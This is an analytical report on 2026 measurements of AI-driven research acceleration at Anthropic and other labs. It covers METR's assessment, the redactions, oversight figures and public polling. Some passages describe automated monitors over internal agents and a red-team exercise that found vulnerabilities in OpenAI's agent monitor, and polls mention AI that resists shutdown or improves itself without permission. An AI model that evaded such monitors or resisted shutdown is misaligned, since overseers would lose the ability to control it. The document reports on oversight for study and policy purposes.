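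To build the index, Anthropic collected about 15,000 research and development tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other internal documents. It arranged them in a hierarchy of 542 headings, 378 of which were the most detailed kinds of task. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude model assigned the level, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026).

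Claude's ratings of its own contribution may be too generous or too harsh, and using a separate copy doesn't remove a bias that both copies share. 박 (2026), in *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개*, a Korean account of the measurements, says that to check the result, outsiders would need a method shared by all companies and a check on the judging model by a third party or another company's model. Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams, and wants them to monitor figures like these.

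Fixed levels can also make gradual change look sudden. If Claude did slightly less than half the work on many kinds of task in February and slightly more than half in August, a large amount of work could move from AL3 to AL4 even though Claude's share of each task had changed only a little. The rise from under 1% to 26% is too large to dismiss, but it doesn't mean that Claude did 26 times as much of the research.

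The weights also affect the result. Anthropic weights tasks by human working time, according to The Rundown AI, and automation changes that time. Suppose people used to spend 40 of every 100 hours on one kind of task, and now spend 4 hours supervising Claude while it does the same work. Claude leads 40% of the work if tasks are weighted by the old hours, but about 6% (4 of 64 hours) if they are weighted by the new ones. An index that used current hours would therefore understate automation most where AI had saved the most time.

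### What Anthropic reports about oversight and computing

About 30,000 agents were working at once on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August 2026. Automated monitors checked all of the agents' actions, according to 박. They examined more than a billion decisions that month and blocked roughly one in 47,000, or more than 20,000 in total.

A second set of monitors checks work that agents have already finished. It flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, and staff read the 50 or so judged most serious, about one in every 2,000. These figures don't show whether the monitors choose the right 50.

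The rate of blocked actions may be low because the agents rarely tried anything dangerous, or because the monitors failed to detect dangerous actions. Anthropic could help outsiders tell which by publishing how many known cases of misbehaviour its monitors catch, and by letting independent testers try to get past them. 박 lists both among the conditions for outside verification.

In one week in July, safety research used 6% of the computing power that went to AI research and development, and 12% of the power that went to research led by AI. Anthropic says safety research often needs less computing than training a frontier model, so the 6% doesn't measure its whole commitment to safety. One week is also a short sample. If a large training run had doubled all the other research computing that week, the safety share would have fallen to about 3% (6 / 194) without any cut in safety work.

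### Claude's research judgement

Anthropic had published other evidence in June, in *When AI builds itself*. It gives each new Claude model a program that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the program run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. Anthropic warns against reading these speedups as gains in real training, because they depend on how inefficient the original program was. People had also set the goal and the measure of success in advance.

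Anthropic also tested whether Claude could choose the next step in research. It found 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed Claude the work up to that point, and asked what to do next. A separate Claude that knew how each session ended then compared Claude's suggestion with the researcher's choice. It judged Mythos Preview's suggestion better 64% of the time, compared with 51% for the best model of November 2025.

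Anthropic deliberately picked these moments because the researcher could have done better, which favoured Claude. On 127 other moments, where the researcher had already chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If both kinds of moment were equally common, Claude would win about 42% of the time overall, so the researchers would be ahead. The improvement between models is better evidence than the 64%, and it is consistent with an index that rates a quarter of the work at AL4 and none at AL5.

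### How much of its code Claude writes

Anthropic reported in June that Claude had written more than 80% of the code that staff accepted into the company's codebase in May. Its leaders had publicly estimated 90% or more, but their estimate included scripts and experimental code. Anthropic considers the 80% figure conservative because its records don't identify everything Claude wrote, and because some of the remaining code came from other automated tools rather than people.

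The leaders' estimate had already met with doubt. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had predicted that AI would soon write 90% of code. In October 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research was sceptical that this had come true in *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* Anthropic's explanation in June partly answers this kind of doubt by separating the broad estimate from the stricter count of merged code.

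In an October 2026 securities filing, Anthropic said Claude had written over 90% of the company's code contributions in September, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026). The increase from 80% may be real, or the new figure may count code differently from the earlier one. The figure is more credible than a remark in an interview because a company can face legal action over false statements in a securities filing. Even if it is accurate, it can mislead readers who don't know what counts as a contribution.

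The filing also reported that the daily amount of code per engineer in the third quarter was over 45 times its 2024 level. Anthropic's figure for the second quarter had been 8 times. If the two figures are comparable, code per engineer rose more than fivefold in one quarter. Useful work is unlikely to have grown as much, and Anthropic had said the eightfold increase was "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. Agents can write longer programs than a person would for the same task, which raises the count.

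### Google DeepMind's steady trend

Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that AI had not significantly accelerated its progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) gives two main reasons. The laboratory's internal index of model capability had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, but Google DeepMind attributed this to more computing power and organisational investment.

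One advantage of a capability index over a count of code or agents is that it measures the models the research produces. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also used benchmark progress, and estimated that Anthropic was improving at 1.9 times its historical rate on clearly defined tasks. AI may have contributed even when the trend is steady, because progress might have slowed without its help if new improvements are getting harder to find.

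This may explain why the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, sounded so different a month later. In an interview published on 29 November, he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*. AI could be a major factor in progress even if that progress is no faster than before. Alternatively, something may have changed since October, or he may have been using the term loosely for any help that AI gives in building its successors. Without newer figures, the October report is the stronger evidence about speed because it rests on a measured trend.

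### Why the figures can't be ranked

The figures for OpenAI (46%), Anthropic (26%) and Google DeepMind (12%) do not show how much of its research each laboratory has automated. They are different kinds of figures, and one laboratory could produce all three kinds at once.

A hypothetical laboratory has 100 coding tasks of equal length, each leading to one code change. Researchers keep 60 tasks for themselves, with AI typing much of the code, and hand 40 to agents. The agents finish 20 alone and need human help with the other 20.

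| Method | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: unaided success on delegated tasks | 20 of 40 | 50% |
| Anthropic: work that AI leads | 20 to 40 of 100 | 20–40% |
| Google DeepMind: changes that need a human | 80 of 100 | 80% |
| Share of code written by AI | Depends on who typed each line | Possibly over 90% |

The Anthropic result is a range because AI can lead a task even if a supervisor steps in. OpenAI's method leaves out the 60 tasks that researchers kept. If researchers kept more of the difficult tasks, OpenAI's figure would rise and the other figures might not change.

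The figures on code are compatible, although they seem to conflict most. If an engineer asks an agent for a change, rejects the first attempt and accepts the second, the change adds to AI's share of the code because the agent wrote every line. It also belongs in Google DeepMind's 88% because a person steered the work.

Success rates from different laboratories aren't directly comparable, even when they have similar names. Anthropic reported a 76% success rate on its most open-ended tasks in May, and OpenAI reported 46% for October, but Anthropic grouped tasks by how open-ended they were, while OpenAI grouped them by length. Each company also used its own AI judge to assess success on its own staff's requests. A fair comparison would need the same tasks, the same judge and the same rules for human help.

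The companies also have reasons to look more or less automated. High figures can impress investors but can also support a case for slowing down. OpenAI released its September figures as its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, was warning of the dangers of faster progress and calling for mandatory safety rules, as Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*. Anthropic's chief executive had called for a coordinated slowdown the same month the company published the automation index. Both companies chose which measures to publish, though none of this shows that either distorted its results. OpenAI argues that a legal duty should replace this voluntary system.

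### Why a share of code is not a speed-up

Suppose a research project takes ten weeks, four for coding and six for everything else. If AI makes coding ten times faster, coding takes 0.4 weeks and the whole project takes 6.4. The project is then only about 1.56 times faster (10 / 6.4).

The general rule is known as Amdahl's law. If a share *p* of the work becomes *s* times faster and the rest doesn't change, the speed-up of the whole is:

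1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p* / *s*)

With coding at 40% of the work, even enormous gains in coding soon stop making much difference.

| How much faster coding becomes | How much faster the project becomes | Length of project |
|---|---|---|
| 8 times | 1.54 times | 6.5 weeks |
| 10 times | 1.56 times | 6.4 weeks |
| 45 times | 1.64 times | 6.1 weeks |
| Coding takes no time | 1.67 times | 6 weeks |

If the 45-fold increase in code per engineer meant that coding was 45 times faster, the project would finish less than half a week sooner than if it were eight times faster. If the extra code needed another week of human review, a tenfold increase in coding speed would make the project only 1.35 times faster (10 / 7.4). Anthropic says review has become a bottleneck as the company produces more code.

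The share of code written by AI doesn't even show how much faster coding has become. An engineer who has AI write all of a program saves no time if describing the program and checking the result take as long as writing it would have.

The calculation can also underestimate the effect of AI, because it assumes that AI speeds up only coding and that the team does the same project in the same way. But agents now monitor training runs and help to analyse results. Faster coding may also let a team test ten ideas where it would once have picked one. Anthropic argues that most progress in AI comes from many small improvements, which is the kind of work that Claude does well. How many more ideas a team can test depends partly on its computing power.

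### The dispute over fourfold productivity

In March 2026 Anthropic asked 130 employees on its research teams how much more they produced with Mythos Preview than they would have without any AI model. The median answer was about four times as much, on projects they would have done anyway. Anthropic also estimated that the productivity gain from AI would have to be roughly ten times larger than the one observed before overall progress doubled. If the observed gain was fourfold, staff would have to become about 40 times as productive.

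Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that these claims are inconsistent. Its author estimates that staff would have to work about 5 times as fast to double overall progress, and understands the figure to be about 8 times in a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If staff really worked 4 times as fast, as the survey's answer suggests, Anthropic would already be close to doubling its rate of progress. The author would then expect very powerful AI much sooner, but wants credible measurements before concluding that.

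Amdahl's law shows how this disagreement could arise. To double the overall rate, AI would have to speed up 51% of the work 40-fold, 57% of it 8-fold, or about 63% of it 5-fold. Neither Anthropic nor Redwood used this formula to reach its estimate, but a modest disagreement about how much of the work depends on staff rather than computing power would be enough to produce estimates as far apart as theirs.

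The survey is weak evidence. METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its sample size, framing and lack of detail in its questions, and noted that people struggle to give well-calibrated answers to such surveys. It is also hard for people to imagine how they would have worked without AI. In April 2026, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced a type of error, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. But without Claude, Anthropic would probably have left most of those errors alone, so Claude didn't save four years of work.

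A commenter on Redwood Research's blog similarly calls measures of the share of work that AI does "relatively useless" because AI changes what work a company chooses to do. This criticism applies to both the 90% figure for code and the fourfold gain in output.

Anthropic accepts some of these objections. In June it said that the true gain in March was probably somewhat lower than fourfold, that many respondents might not have thought carefully about possible biases, and that METR had found that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them. It still considered the overall claim plausible, because a significant fraction of its technical staff seemed to do their core work several times faster. Another comment on Redwood's blog reports that Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, had named better data on research acceleration as a priority for the year. Clark later set the direction for the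 September measurements, which give outsiders far more detail than the survey did. However, the automation index measures who leads the work, so it can't show how much faster the work goes.

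## METR's assessment inside Anthropic

On 5 November 2026, after eleven weeks of work inside Anthropic, METR estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before. The estimate addresses the question of speed, which Anthropic's automation index leaves open. Anthropic then removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so readers can check only part of the reasoning.

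### What METR saw

The assessment ran from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) says METR staffed it with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, which comes to roughly 28 weeks of one person's work. METR interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power used for training, headcount and AI use.

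METR called this access unprecedented in a passage that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The data also included measurements from different stages of training, Anthropic's analyses of how much AI was speeding up its work, and forecasts for a future model.

But METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). Anthropic could decline individual requests. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that METR never tried the unreleased models and had not asked to. METR relied on the scores that Anthropic had recorded for them.

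Midway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and making models more capable. METR had not yet reached a conclusion, so no one outside Anthropic has yet confirmed its published figures on safety computing.

METR took no payment. Anthropic gave it free tokens, which it used mostly to analyse data.

### How a trend in test scores becomes a speed-up

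METR's main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score designed by Epoch AI that combines results from many benchmarks. A single benchmark measures progress over several years poorly, because early models all score near zero on a hard test and later models all score near the maximum on an easy one. The index puts early and later models on one scale by estimating each model's capability and each test's difficulty.

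METR compared how fast Anthropic's scores rose before and after October 2025. Suppose the index had risen by 10 points a year from March 2024 to October 2025, and by 19 points a year after that. The speed-up is the new rate divided by the old one:

19 / 10 = 1.9

The points are invented, but 1.9 is METR's central estimate. It means that in the year from October 2025 Anthropic made about as much progress as it previously made in 1.9 years. It doesn't mean that the newest models are 1.9 times as capable as the old ones. The 95% confidence interval is 1.5 to 2.8, or 15 to 28 points a year in this example.

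Unreleased models affected the result. METR dated each model from the day it became available to most Anthropic employees, so a model that customers never received could be included. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic's earlier estimate, in its safety report on a Haiku model, was about 1.7, and that adding recent internal models raised it to about 1.9.

Someone who looked only at public models could argue that Claude Mythos Preview was a single large jump and that progress had otherwise continued at its old pace. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of that model, suggested that Anthropic might have used an unusual amount of computing power to train it, in which case later models could fall back towards the old trend. The newer internal models, which people who followed only product launches could not see, made a lasting change look more likely. METR was confident that faster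 growth in the computing power used for training did not explain the acceleration.

### Why the estimate could be 1.1 or 2.9

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The choice of which models to include and the assumptions behind the index matter at least as much.

| Basis of the estimate | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Main analysis, Anthropic's models only | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
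| Alternative ways of analysing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement, including unpublished evidence | About 2; 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The widest range of estimates comes from varying the assumption about how task difficulty is distributed. Suppose a new model solves ten tasks that the previous one failed. The new model is only slightly better if those tasks are slightly harder than the ones the old model could do, but much better if they are spread far up the scale of difficulty. The scores alone don't show which is true, and METR found that most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well. All of them gave a figure above 1, so the evidence that Anthropic has sped up is much stronger than the evidence about how much.

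The result also depends on the earlier rate. If Anthropic's progress before October 2025 was unusually slow, a return to normal would look like acceleration. In the example, recent progress is 19 points a year, so raising the earlier rate from 10 points a year to 13.6 would cut the speed-up from 1.9 to 1.4.

METR gave two possible explanations for the lower figure of 1.4 that it got using every developer's models. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would make 1.9 an overestimate. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, so that the rivals' scores are a less reliable guide to real ability. The analysis of Mythos Preview had raised nearly the opposite possibility, that Anthropic tunes its models more heavily to the tests it uses internally. Outsiders can't decide between these explanations without running the same tests on the same models,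 some of which aren't available to them.

Another problem is that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, meaning the best models solve nearly everything in them. The estimate also covers only tasks with clear criteria for success, and METR is uncertain how far it applies to other work, such as deciding which research problem is worth a year of effort.

"About twice as fast" is therefore a judgement informed by the index and by evidence readers can't see. Most but not all of the team agreed with it.

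### How much of the speed-up AI caused

A company can improve its models faster because AI does more of the research, or because it hires better people, discovers a better technique or buys more computers. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures of AI progress, and attributed it to a new kind of model, the reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering. A faster trend is therefore not in itself evidence of automated research.

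METR tentatively guesses that AI caused most of Anthropic's current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. This guess is separate from the estimate of 1.9, and weaker. METR thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025, and that AI had become the main cause by October 2026. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the speed-up to attribute to AI.

In interviews with METR, one researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and with AI's help they now tried far more ideas. But another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Researchers told METR that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own, though they saw early signs that it might soon.

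In informal Slack polls, staff voted with emoji on how much faster the best internal model made them at their own work, and the average answer was about 12 times. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Even if the figure were accurate, the company's overall gain could be much smaller. By Amdahl's law, making 41% of the work 12 times faster makes the whole only 1.6 times faster.

METR's two estimates also imply a factor of about 1.6, on a simple reading. If progress is now 1.9 times its old rate, the increase is 0.9. If AI caused 80% of that, or 0.72, the rate without the additional help from AI would have been 1.18. Progress is then 1.61 times as fast as it would have been (1.9 / 1.18). The table shows how the answer changes with other assumptions.

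| Overall speed-up | Share of the increase due to AI | How much AI multiplied the rate of progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 80% | 1.30 |
| 1.9 | 50% | 1.31 |
| 1.9 | 80% | 1.61 |
| 2.8 | 80% | 2.06 |

A reader who accepts the central estimate but doubts the attribution to AI would therefore conclude that AI had sped up progress by about a third rather than two thirds. These figures count only the help AI has added since the earlier period. Staff already used AI in 2024 and 2025, so a comparison with a company that had no AI would give somewhat higher figures.

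### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's post. According to METR, Anthropic described its redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is the commercial argument for secrecy, but it is also a safety argument for anyone who wants AI development to go more slowly.

METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It used that right and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The withheld material included key intermediate measurements, estimates of how fast training methods were improving, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to remove.

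Lorica reports that METR found no obvious obstacle that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. That may be the most consequential finding in the assessment, because it concerns what happens next, but readers can't see which obstacles METR considered. If the main one was a shortage of computing power, for example, an economist or a chip specialist might judge that obstacle quite differently.

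### Two versions of the August risk report

Anthropic published its second risk report on 14 August 2026. It runs to 186 pages and covers February to July, according to a commentary titled *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). In the public version, Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Benzinga (2026), Anthropic also said it had become less confident in this assessment because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in its models.

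METR read a private version, which was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". According to Brinsa, METR used numbers from this version to calculate that one of the company's leading indicators pointed to a speed-up of 1.97. METR thought that "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public than "less than two".

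Anthropic's public statement that research was not yet twice as fast was literally true, since its estimate was a factor of 1.97, and the company's doubts about that estimate gave it some reason for the wording. But a reader could reasonably have imagined a factor of 1.3, and the public report didn't contain the information needed to tell the difference.

The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy attaches consequences to the pace of research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the models it had on 15 July were low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed their early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further after reading the November assessment, concluding in a post that Mowshowitz quotes that Anthropic appeared to have crossed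 the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its policy.

METR published the review on the same day as its main assessment, 83 days after the public risk report and 113 days after the date of the models it concerned. In that time Anthropic released more information. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's safety report on Claude Opus 5.5, published about six weeks before METR's assessment, put the speed-up at 1.5 or more.

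### The case for trusting METR

METR alone controlled its methods and conclusions, and its record suggests it is willing to disagree with Anthropic. In May 2026, METR found that the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. In the November review, METR also criticised the wording of a public statement based on a document that only it and Anthropic had read, which it would have had little reason to do if it mainly wanted to please Anthropic.

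The result also seems to have surprised METR's team, which makes it less likely that they simply found what they were looking for. Mowshowitz writes that they had not expected substantial acceleration, though he thought they should have.

METR also disclosed a conflict of interest. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR doesn't appear to depend on Anthropic for money. It says it raised around $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026.

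Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. Brinsa, who quotes the post from an Associated Press report, says McCandlish also acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check. His agreement only modestly supports METR's conclusions, because he and METR looked at the same evidence and could have misread it in the same way.

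### The case against

METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain how to put it together. Readers would benefit from seeing how other experts interpret the evidence, but the redactions prevent this, so readers have to trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty. METR itself says that the public has to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal.

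Readers also cannot tell whether the missing evidence would strengthen or weaken METR's conclusion. Mowshowitz reads METR as implying that it has a stronger case than the one it could publish. That is a fair reading of how METR describes its evidence, but a reader who accepts it is trusting METR about the quality of the evidence as well as the conclusion.

Anthropic also influenced what METR saw. It recorded the test scores, could turn down requests, and dropped the check on computing power. METR depends on such companies for future access, and noted that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect that access. There is no sign that METR softened its findings for this reason, but an evaluator that can lose its access is in a weaker position than a financial auditor whose client is legally required to hire one.

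Cotra (2026) had made a broader objection in September in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, written in a personal capacity. In Cotra's view, the science of how people might lose control of AI is too young for "verifying" and "auditing" to mean much. Companies don't make standardised claims that an auditor could confirm or refute, and there are no settled methods for measuring the risk. Accountants can audit a company in private because everyone agrees on how to count revenue, but researchers don't agree on how to measure research acceleration, and are unlikely to if they can't examine the evidence behind the most important estimates.

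The published scores are enough to conclude that Anthropic has probably sped up. METR's word is good evidence that the increase is large, because METR saw more than anyone else outside the company and had little reason to exaggerate. The estimate that AI caused 80% of the increase deserves much less confidence, because it is a guess by METR's own account, it depends heavily on judgement, and the interviews that METR could describe don't point to a single cause.

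### Anthropic's plan for embedded evaluators

Anthropic wants more arrangements of this kind. On 15 October 2026, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had begun to give a METR team access similar to an employee's, and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as evaluators, and had begun talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face.

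Anthropic argues that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. It would instead let evaluators see the information and publish their conclusions with whatever evidence they can share. It wants these evaluators to be expert and independent, and says they shouldn't hold shares in the company they evaluate. Anthropic could still refuse METR's requests in the assessment that ended two weeks after the trade-press report by Abdullahi (2026), although the report's headline, *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*, may suggest that METR could look at anything.

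METR's terms have varied a great deal from one project to the next.

| Project | What METR worked from | The companies' control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, February to March 2026 | Tests of internal models; non-public evidence | Could approve which non-public evidence METR disclosed; no editorial control |
| Evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | Scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, one interview and ten working days of testing | Anthropic could review and edit the text |
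| Review of the misalignment section of the August risk report, October 2026 | Anthropic's internal risk report only | Anthropic could veto or redact; it redacted nothing |
| Assessment of research acceleration, November 2026 | Eleven weeks of internal data and interviews | Anthropic could redact non-public information; METR could disclose that it had |

The row on Mythos 5.1 comes from METR (2026), which signed off on the final text. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) stated in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that they had joined before the October announcement and expected different terms in future.

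METR had better formal terms for its November assessment than for its misalignment review, but the public saw less of the evidence. The misalignment review was a short review of a document Anthropic had written, so Anthropic had little to withhold. The eleven weeks of training data and forecasts in the November assessment contained far more that a rival could use. Deeper access may therefore produce better-informed conclusions that are harder to check, unless the limits on redaction also become stricter.

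### Whether other laboratories have agreed

METR's list of publications up to 5 November includes no comparable assessment of research acceleration at another developer. Google, Meta and OpenAI accepted outside scrutiny in the pilot early in the year, which examined whether agents inside the companies could deliberately cause harm. It did not try to measure the pace of research. METR reported that, except where its report noted otherwise, none of the four companies had withheld information important to its conclusions. So developers can sometimes give an evaluator access without hiding the main evidence.

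OpenAI has since allowed a closer examination of one internal system, the software that monitors its agents. A METR employee and a Redwood Research employee spent three weeks trying to defeat it and found several new vulnerabilities. They published the results on 22 October. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI says it has fixed the vulnerabilities that affected systems in use, but METR has not verified this.

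More companies may follow, since Anthropic says that the signatories of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. The pledge could lead to months of access or a few days of supervised testing, and the public would learn very different amounts from each.

### How the public could learn more

METR has published a proposal for keeping the public better informed about the risk of people losing control of AI systems. Earlier, in July 2026, it outlined which questions outside investigators should answer after an agent misbehaves, what access they might need and how they should share their findings. Readers can use METR's disclosures about redactions to see where to be cautious, but the disclosures are not a substitute for the redacted evidence.

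Another option is to let more people see the redacted material. If a second team independently reached a figure near two from the same evidence, readers would have less reason to worry that the result depended on how METR interpreted it. But each additional person with access increases the risk of a leak. METR had two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models, though METR believes they obtained no sensitive information in either incident.

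Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but accepted them in exchange for getting the assessment. He supports a proposal by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena Anthropic, so that lawmakers could read the full assessment even if the company objected. They would probably need technical advisers to interpret it, given how uncertain METR and Anthropic's own researchers were, and the public would still depend on what lawmakers chose to disclose.

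## What polls show the public knows and thinks

Polls show that most Americans worry about AI, but give almost no evidence of whether they know how laboratories use it. A search of American polls from 2025 and 2026 found no questions about developers' internal use of AI or about AI research automation, and only a few that touch on recursive self-improvement. Polls that the search missed, including any from other countries, may have included such questions. Awareness of AI research automation is probably low, but nobody seems to have measured it.

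### Recognising AI in everyday products

Between 26 November and 4 December 2024, Gallup asked nearly 4,000 American adults whether they had used an AI-enabled product in the past week; 36% said yes, 50% said no and 14% were unsure. Gallup also asked about six common products that use AI: virtual assistants, navigation apps, weather forecasts, social media, streaming services and online shopping. Maese's *Americans Use AI in Everyday Products Without Realizing It* reports that 99% had used at least one of them that week. Half of those who had answered no had used five or six.

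Gallup concluded that nearly two thirds of Americans don't realise they use AI. Some of them may disagree with Gallup about what counts as AI. Gallup defined it as "computer systems able to perform tasks that normally require human intelligence", and a person who checks a weather forecast could reasonably doubt that it qualifies. Use of virtual assistants such as Alexa or Siri is better evidence that people fail to recognise AI, since 35% of those who said they had not used AI had used one.

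The survey is also two years old, and chatbots have since made AI more obvious. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a University of Pennsylvania survey from June and July 2026, 79% of adults said they had used AI in the past month. Gallup asked about use over a week, so its figure isn't directly comparable.

If people often fail to recognise AI in products they use every day, such as navigation apps, they are unlikely to discover business or laboratory use from their own experience. Someone whose insurer uses AI to sort claims may see only a letter, and nobody outside a laboratory sees one model write training code for the next. But people also learn from the news about things they never encounter, so Gallup's 36% can't be used to estimate how many people know that AI writes most of the code at leading laboratories.

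### The autumn 2026 polls

Several pollsters asked about the dangers of AI in the second half of September 2026. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that most Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it, and worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) described a Politico poll in which most Americans accepted that AI could destroy humanity.

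Two other polls gave more detail. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) presented results from AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and NORC at the University of Chicago. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) covered human survival, safety standards and trust in AI companies. Some of the wording below comes from the Associated Press report on the AP-NORC results, which Fortune published as *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026).

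| Poll | Date and sample | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBS News | Published 18 September; Americans | Whether AI models will act on their own to harm people | Most worry that they will |
| AP-NORC | 24–28 September; 2,140 adults, ±2.9 points | The pace of AI development | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |
| AP-NORC | The same | How important it is for the government to keep AI under human control | About 8 in 10 "extremely" or "very" important |
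| Quinnipiac University Poll | Published 30 September; US adults | Concern that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival | 38% very concerned, 35% somewhat concerned |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | The same | Requiring AI developers to meet independent safety standards, even if it slows development | 86% support, 9% oppose |

Not all of the 73% who are concerned about human survival expect a catastrophe. Quinnipiac asked about what future systems "could potentially" do, and nearly half of the 73% were only somewhat concerned. On a different question, 27% of 3,008 registered voters surveyed between 29 May and 3 June thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). The results are compatible, because someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5% might be very concerned without calling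 it likely.

In a Quinnipiac poll, 52% of respondents were more worried about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% were more worried about autonomous agents. The poll also found that 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and another 47% wanted them to slow down.

### The nearest questions to laboratory use

The polls that come closest to covering recursive self-improvement are connected with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI. In February 2026, the institute's *AI Principles* (2026) asked 1,004 likely voters whether they agreed that developers must not design AI systems able to copy themselves, improve themselves without human involvement, prevent people from shutting them down, or control weapons of mass destruction. Of these voters, 62% strongly agreed, 14% somewhat agreed and 18% were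 not sure. Respondents could agree because of the weapons clause alone, so the 76% who agreed is not a measure of opposition to AI research automation.

An earlier survey on the institute's website separated the issues better. In autumn 2025, 2,000 adults surveyed for Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) read descriptions of two kinds of future AI and judged possible reasons for and against developing each. For "expert-level" AI, 59% considered "systems improving without human permission" a good reason not to develop it. For "superhuman" AI, 64% considered systems improving beyond human intervention a good reason not to.

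Respondents read that superhuman AI systems could design better ones, and that many researchers thought the step from expert-level to superhuman AI might take only months or weeks. Few respondents thought expert-level AI would quickly lead to superhuman AI. This is the closest any of these polls comes to asking whether people believe in rapid recursive self-improvement. But respondents were answering about imagined future systems after reading an explanation, so their answers don't show what the public already knew or what it thinks about today's laboratories.

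Poll questions about regulation mostly concern the release of models. In June 2026, the AI Policy Institute asked 1,007 likely voters whether companies should have to submit their most advanced models for government review before releasing them (*AI Toplines*, 2026). About 65% preferred a required review and 22% a voluntary one. This kind of review would not cover a model that a laboratory used for months but never released. One statement in the poll was about building AI, and 82% agreed with it that companies should not build systems smarter than humans until they can show how to control them. The statement did not specify whether people or AI would build those systems.

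Other polls asked about related matters:

- Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from March, found that 76% thought businesses were not doing enough to be transparent about their use of AI. The question covered all businesses, and the figure had been 73% in April 2025.
- Napolitan News Service (2026) asked 1,000 registered voters in March how closely they followed news about the US government's own AI programs. Only 15% said very closely, and 38% said somewhat closely.
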